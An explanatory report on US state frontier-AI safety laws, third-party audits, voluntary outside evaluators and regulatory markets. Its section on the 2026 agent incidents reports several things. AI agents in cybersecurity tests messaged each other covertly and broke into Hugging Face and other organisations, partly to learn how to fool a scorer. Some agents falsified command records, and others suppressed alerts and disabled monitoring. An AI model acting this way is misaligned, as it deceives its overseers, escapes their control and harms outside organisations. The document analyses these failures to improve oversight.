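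New York differs in having a dedicated supervisor. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and authorises that office to adopt rules implementing the law. The law firm Davis Polk says the office will enforce some of the duties and the Attorney General will enforce the others.

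The power to make rules may matter more than any difference in the text. According to the New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must describe their safety plans "in detail". The office could make rules defining how much detail is enough, and revise them as testing methods improve. That would make it harder for a developer to comply with a page of generalities. It is less clear whether the office could require a framework to be strict as well as detailed. Developers might argue that the power to implement the act does not include setting safety thresholds that the legislature left to them.

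The office will also have its own income and a register of the companies it supervises. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the office's costs. Unlike a company that pays an auditor, a developer cannot switch to a more lenient office. But the payments don't guarantee that the office can hire the specialists it needs, because it will have to compete with California for the same small pool.

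Negotiated amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. An earlier text would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted version of each safety protocol. In the final version, the new office receives developers' safety reports instead (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). How much the office learns from these reports will depend partly on how much of the underlying evidence it can see.

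### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

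Illinois's audit requirement addresses a weakness that the California and New York laws share. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the requirement with laws that rely on documents the developer creates and on the developer's own account of its compliance. In Illinois, an outside auditor will have to look for evidence that this account is true, though how much that adds depends on what the auditor can see.

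Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take the company's word. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Both would cover the full range of relevant systems and processes, but only the top one would rule out deception.

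Auditors are supposed to get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. Brundage and colleagues mention access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They think audits of frontier AI should start at AAL-1, and the leading developers should soon move up to AAL-2.

An AAL-1 audit would probably be too limited for Illinois. The framework the act requires also covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor who examined one released model could say little about these. To judge whether the whole company complied, the auditor would need something closer to AAL-2.

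A framework might promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons before staff use the model extensively. An auditor with the documents typical of an AAL-1 audit could check whether the test report for a released model supports what the company published about it. Checking that every model was tested is harder, because the auditor would need records of training runs and computing power to look for models the company had left off its list. An AAL-2 auditor might see many of these records but could not be certain that they were complete, so it could conclude only that it found no breach in the evidence it examined. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level of assurance, which would help readers avoid mistaking such a conclusion for proof of compliance.

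Even a good compliance audit does not test whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The audits are also annual, so a developer could start using a more capable model just after one audit and not face the next for nearly a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

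The result also depends on who conducts the audit. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep its client happy. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has raised the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial relationships, imposing waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and using standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Newsom's panel suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies.

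Illinois officials will at least be able to read the audits. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), which described the bill before the governor signed it, says that developers must send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General and publish a redacted version. Developers must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. After several years, officials could see which auditors never report problems. They would need back-checks, and staff who understood the results, to tell whether those auditors had careful clients or low standards.

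### Three states and federal law

A developer with customers throughout the country will have to satisfy all three states:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
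| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit required | No | No | Every year |

The Illinois deadline and recipients come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Newsom's panel recommended that California shorten its deadline to 48 hours.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and already a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them part of a growing patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the duties are similar but three sets of officials will interpret them. This is less dangerous than a system in which a company needs approval from only one authority and can choose the most lenient. Here the developer has to satisfy every state whose law applies to it, so the strictest requirement will often become the effective one. The Illinois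 audit could therefore help people in states without such a law, because developers generally offer the same models nationwide. However, scarce experts will be split between several state offices.

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of California's, if OES has designated that standard. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer tells OES that it will follow the designated standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules for as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it breaks California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose this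 option. OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying.

The clause applies only to the section on incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework, comply with it and report on its models. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If developers report only to a federal agency, OES could lose its most direct information about incidents unless that agency shares it. Davis Polk says New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives for incident reporting.

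Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would go much further. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI and sought a uniform national policy. But an executive order does not by itself override a state statute, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding any of the three state laws. In late November 2026, Tam's summary in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* listed bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, incident reporting and pre-release evaluations, none of which had yet become law.

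The next Congress might change this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could plausibly get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto would be hard to get. He sees signs of wider support for a few measures, including mandatory incident reporting. A federal law limited to incident reporting could fit within SB 53's equivalence clause and leave the rest of the state system in place. A broader law could replace the state frameworks and the Illinois audit with something stricter or weaker.

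SB 53 also makes an exception, without any action by Congress, when one of its requirements strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract then prevails, so a federal agency buying a model could agree to terms that prevent the developer from meeting that requirement. The exception applies only to the extent of the conflict, but it could limit what the state can learn about models built for defence or intelligence work, which are already among the hardest for outsiders to examine.

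## The 2026 agent incidents and the voluntary checks that followed

The state laws rely mostly on developers to notice and report their own failures. Several incidents in 2026 tested how well developers do this, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-documented case, the victim caught the agents and announced the attack before the developer realised the agents were its own.

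The leading developers then promised to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices more closely. These promises are voluntary, and the developers still choose the outsiders and partly control what those outsiders can see and publish.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

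Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's announcement, and Dubach gives the date Hugging Face cut off the agents.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI saw some of this |
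| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | A software service that agents had taken over crashed | OpenAI's responders took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
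| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the agents' role nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. The authorities first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's account of its initial response lists the companies it contacted but no government body.

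Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One was an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff worked out that agents in the test were using the software service to leave each other messages. The service crashed a week later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

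As at Boeing, some employees had the crucial information, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The reason may be different, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone pressed these employees to keep quiet. They may just have lacked a clear rule about when to escalate.

OpenAI also had a control that could have caught the agents. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests, which involved an internal model with reduced safeguards and were where OpenAI needed monitoring most. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, knowing what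 to look for.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. It also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore have to justify continuing a run, whereas the 27 June run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. A supervisor could check compliance fairly easily by triggering test alerts and seeing whether anyone pauses the run.

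The monitors need checking too. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That month, the non-profit evaluator METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. This was close to a second-order check, because they tested the system OpenAI uses to check its own agents.

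### Late disclosure at other companies

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, so more than three months may have passed between the first breach and its disclosure. Anthropic attributed the breaches to relying too heavily on a single layer of containment, a third-party test environment (Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*). Both companies had weakened their models' safeguards for the tests, which made the remaining barrier more important.

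Developers have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards openness even when unsure how significant one is.

California's Attorney General counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. They allegedly include unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The total is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect how thoroughly OpenAI has searched. The company has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, and a developer that searched less would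 find fewer incidents.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Systematic logs would make the companies' totals easier to compare, because a supervisor could see how hard each company had looked for incidents.

### What the outside reviewers could see at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about which models took part and what the agents did and why. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment, but they used about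 $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided for free.

OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset, and OpenAI could have missed or withheld important records. To test for this, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor could use the same method on any file that a developer supplies, although in this case both sets of records came from OpenAI.

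The review found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's blog post gives none of these figures. The two accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online, though it also discusses their interest in how the test was graded. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, keeping the answers out of reach would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

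Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI's blog post does not mention this. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors of frontier AI depend heavily on records of what agents did, so they will need logs that the agents cannot alter.

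The amount of material was another problem. If all three reviewers worked on all six days, each had about 72 transcripts to review per day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). So they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors, expected they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they could not have done the investigation in that time without AI help.

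OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the reviewers' report, and the reviewers could state whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They noted one redaction about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

The limits on the review's scope mattered more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it either.

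They could therefore say a lot about how the agents behaved, but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. OpenAI had outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but they were working for its lawyers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October.

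Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the main terms, which let Anthropic's employees share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

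METR is the only evaluator with this much access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes three tiers. The table compares them with the terms of the Hugging Face review.

| | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face review at OpenAI | Data that OpenAI supplies, and interviews with staff | The evaluators publish; OpenAI can redact anything non-public |
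| Anthropic, first tier | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what an employee on the risk team sees | The evaluator publishes; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |

A first-tier evaluator is much less independent than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish any alarming findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Until then, a reassuring first-tier review warrants some caution, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a critical one.

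METR can publicly question a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers.

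That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to build powerful models faster could increase the risk. METR's right to describe redactions was also useful, because it let METR publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which METR itself thought was open to several interpretations. A government official with access to the unredacted report could check this, but the reported terms do not provide for such access.

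The redaction rights are also less clear than they first appeared. METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a broader right than the one Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, which covered only certain categories. The assessment may have had its own terms, but the difference is a good reason for evaluators to state the terms in every report, as METR did.

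Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and METR cannot order Anthropic to change. If METR finds something seriously wrong, it can tell Anthropic and the public, but it depends on Anthropic, Anthropic's customers or a government to act. Unlike a bank, Anthropic also chose who examines it.

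### OpenAI's pledge and the White House Accord

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would also expand access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The negotiations were difficult at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported in October that the companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose limits on access.

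President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord is voluntary, so whoever oversees it would have no power under it to punish a company. A pledge to work with an independent evaluator also leaves most of the important terms open. A company might hire an evaluator on terms like those of Anthropic's first tier, with a veto over what the evaluator publishes, and claim to have kept the pledge. If the overseer published minimum terms for access and publication, the public could at least see which companies fell short.

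### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement at length. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

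OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called what happened a significant breach of trust. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The report is quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi, who sides with the researchers. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to working with outside evaluators.

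Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss employees who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But an evaluator needs employees who will say where the problems are. Employees who think they could lose their jobs over an unclear rule about what they can share will probably say less, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

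Anthropic's terms with METR reduce this problem by specifying what employees can share and listing the exceptions. Legal protection would also help, since SB 53's special protections for safety staff do not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

OpenAI's work with METR continued after the dismissals. The test of its monitoring system came out on 22 October, though much of the work may have happened earlier.

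### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, in the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit includes a public-nuisance claim, which alleges that OpenAI put the public at risk by testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July could help the state argue this. In OpenAI's favour, the agents used previously unknown flaws in the software service.

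In the consumer-protection claim, the state alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight of its experimental tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This claim doesn't require a law that sets AI safety standards, because the state can measure OpenAI's conduct against the company's own promises. But like SB 53, it gives developers a reason to promise less.

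Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry by supplying mainly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. No court has yet tested the allegations.

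If the complaint is accurate, three invited reviewers got far more from OpenAI in six days than the state got with a subpoena. OpenAI had more reason to help the reviewers, who had agreed to its limits on their questions and could not punish it. The lawsuit may make developers more careful about what they show evaluators, since a published finding can become evidence in court. Bonta's complaint already cites OpenAI's report that its agents had disabled monitoring. But the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including those on why the run continued on 27 June.

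## Private regulators licensed by government

No government appointed the evaluators who examined OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and they worked on terms those companies had accepted. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a more formal arrangement, called a regulatory market. Governments would license private organisations to regulate AI developers, and every developer would have to hire one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) first set out the idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed it. A law journal published an updated version of the second paper in 2026. Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper came out, and the scheme would regulate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

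A private regulator in this system would need a licence from the government and money from developers. Most of the debate about the proposal is over whether the government or the developers would have more influence on the regulator.

### How a regulatory market would work

The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators then devise methods for achieving these outcomes, and get a licence if they can show that their methods work. Developers must sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulator can write rules, demand data, build monitoring software and, if the government authorises it, fine its clients. The government audits the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

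Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to solve two problems. Governments struggle to turn goals into workable technical requirements. When industry bodies write the requirements instead, they end up deciding which risks are acceptable, a decision Hadfield and Clark think belongs to elected governments. In a regulatory market, the government would make that decision, and the prospect of profit would draw engineers and investors into building better tests. In 2020, Clark and Hadfield suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up in such a market.

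Their most detailed example for frontier AI is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would award the licences. To get one, a company would have to show that its work justified high confidence that a model would resist the best available attacks by people seeking help making biological toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and make the requirement more specific as they learned more.

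A government can count car crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but a year without a biological attack is almost no evidence that the red-teaming in this example was good. The experts would have to judge the methods instead, which takes much of the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to hire more experts. They also say that the licence would set the quality, so private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, but that works only if the government notices when quality falls.

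The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only a dozen or so frontier developers, this would reduce the government's work very little. If five regulators shared twelve clients evenly, each would have two or three, and losing one could cost it a third to a half of its income. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI.

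The scheme has a clearer advantage across borders. One private regulator could hold licences from several countries, so a developer could satisfy all of them through a single contract while each country kept its own requirements. A similar programme for medical devices began full operation in 2017. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit report from an approved private auditor, and programme officials watch some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers like having a single audit, but they would like it whether or not the auditors were strict. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well the programme worked, and warned that governments might each leave the oversight to the others.

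### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a similar but voluntary system. Fathom is an American non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), a mechanism that California has since written into law. A state would set safety goals and license IVOs, which would write technical criteria and test models from developers that applied. Models that passed would get a seal of approval, and the state could also give their developers some protection against tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. Models that fell below the standard would lose their certification, and IVOs that lost their independence from industry would lose their licences.

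Legal protection gives developers a stronger reason to apply for certification, but it also makes a bad certificate more harmful. People injured by an unsafe model that passed a weak check can still sue without this protection, but having it in place could defeat their claim and give the developer less reason to be careful. A state could limit this danger by withdrawing the protection from any developer that misled its IVO.

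Fathom also wants states to recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences, so that a national system could grow without an act of Congress. Developers might then look for the most lenient IVO in the most lenient state. To prevent this, each state would need to be willing to reject certificates from states with weak standards, which would bring back some of the patchwork that Fathom wants to avoid.

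### A model of how to pay private regulators

The government could add its own payments to the fees that private regulators collect. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies what those payments should reward. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that have worked best for others.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to do good work, which costs 1 unit more than poor work. A good regulator catches an unsafe company with a probability of 0.6, and a poor one never does. The companies see which kind of regulator they have, then compete in pairs to be first to market. A company that skips safety work is faster, but it risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. If caught, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

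In the main example, a company that cuts corners is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% risk of disaster. When its rival is safe, a company can expect a payoff of about 49 if it is also safe and 60 if it cuts corners. Both companies therefore cut corners, and each ends up with only 30. A good regulator reduces the expected payoff from cutting corners against a safe rival to about 44, which makes safety the better choice.

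Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for situations where society would prefer both companies to be safe, but without regulation they learn to be unsafe. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. These figures are high partly because the basic model counts only the loss to the company. When Bova and colleagues included harm to other people in the model, regulation was worthwhile in many more cases.

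The table compares what a regulator earns after costs under two kinds of payment, when the payment is 1.2. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that missed an unsafe company.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
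|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, poor work always pays regulators better. A bounty above about 1.67 would make good work profitable as long as companies stayed unsafe. But once companies responded to a good regulator by behaving safely, the regulator would lose its income because it would have no one left to catch. In the long run, regulators in the model stop investing and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

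The vigilant payment rewards a good regulator for deterring companies, even when it catches nobody. If companies are safe only under a good regulator, regulators earn more by doing good work as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of that work, which is 1. This result is unstable because once companies are always safe, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Some regulators then become complacent, and some companies become unsafe again. Under this scheme, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone do good work.

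The assumptions about detection matter a great deal. Bova and colleagues chose the detection rate of 0.6 because it brought companies' behaviour in the model closest to what society would want. They were not estimating what real auditors achieve, and they say nobody knows in advance what rate a real market would reach. The model also assumes that companies can tell a good regulator from a poor one.

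The most demanding assumption is that the government always discovers the unsafe companies that regulators missed, because it can take the payment back only when it does. If it discovered only one in ten, a poor regulator would usually keep its payment, and the government would have to pay more than 10 units, instead of just over 1, to make good work the better choice. But a government that could find most of the failures itself would have much less need for private regulators.

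The model also leaves out the problem that worries critics most, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them pick lenient ones, and it does not include collusion. Bova and colleagues expect that companies in a real market would probably pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

Bova and colleagues also compared the private market with a single government regulator that caught unsafe companies at the same rate. Unlike the market, the government regulator stopped all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. They still prefer the market, because the government regulator also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. But they find that this drawback matters little when the potential harm to outsiders is large. For catastrophic risks, direct regulation therefore seems better in their model, provided that the government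 can detect unsafe systems as well as a private regulator can, which Hadfield and Clark doubt.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence about paying auditors than any model. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. The system had strong formal safeguards, as an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Still, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably had not taken them.

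Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

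- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
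- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention, but the colleges found only 19% there.

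Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants in the suspicious band for particulate matter but back-checks found 14% there.

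The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under it polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had used those penalties in the year before the study, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. Honest audits would probably have had less effect under a regulator that rarely acted on violations.

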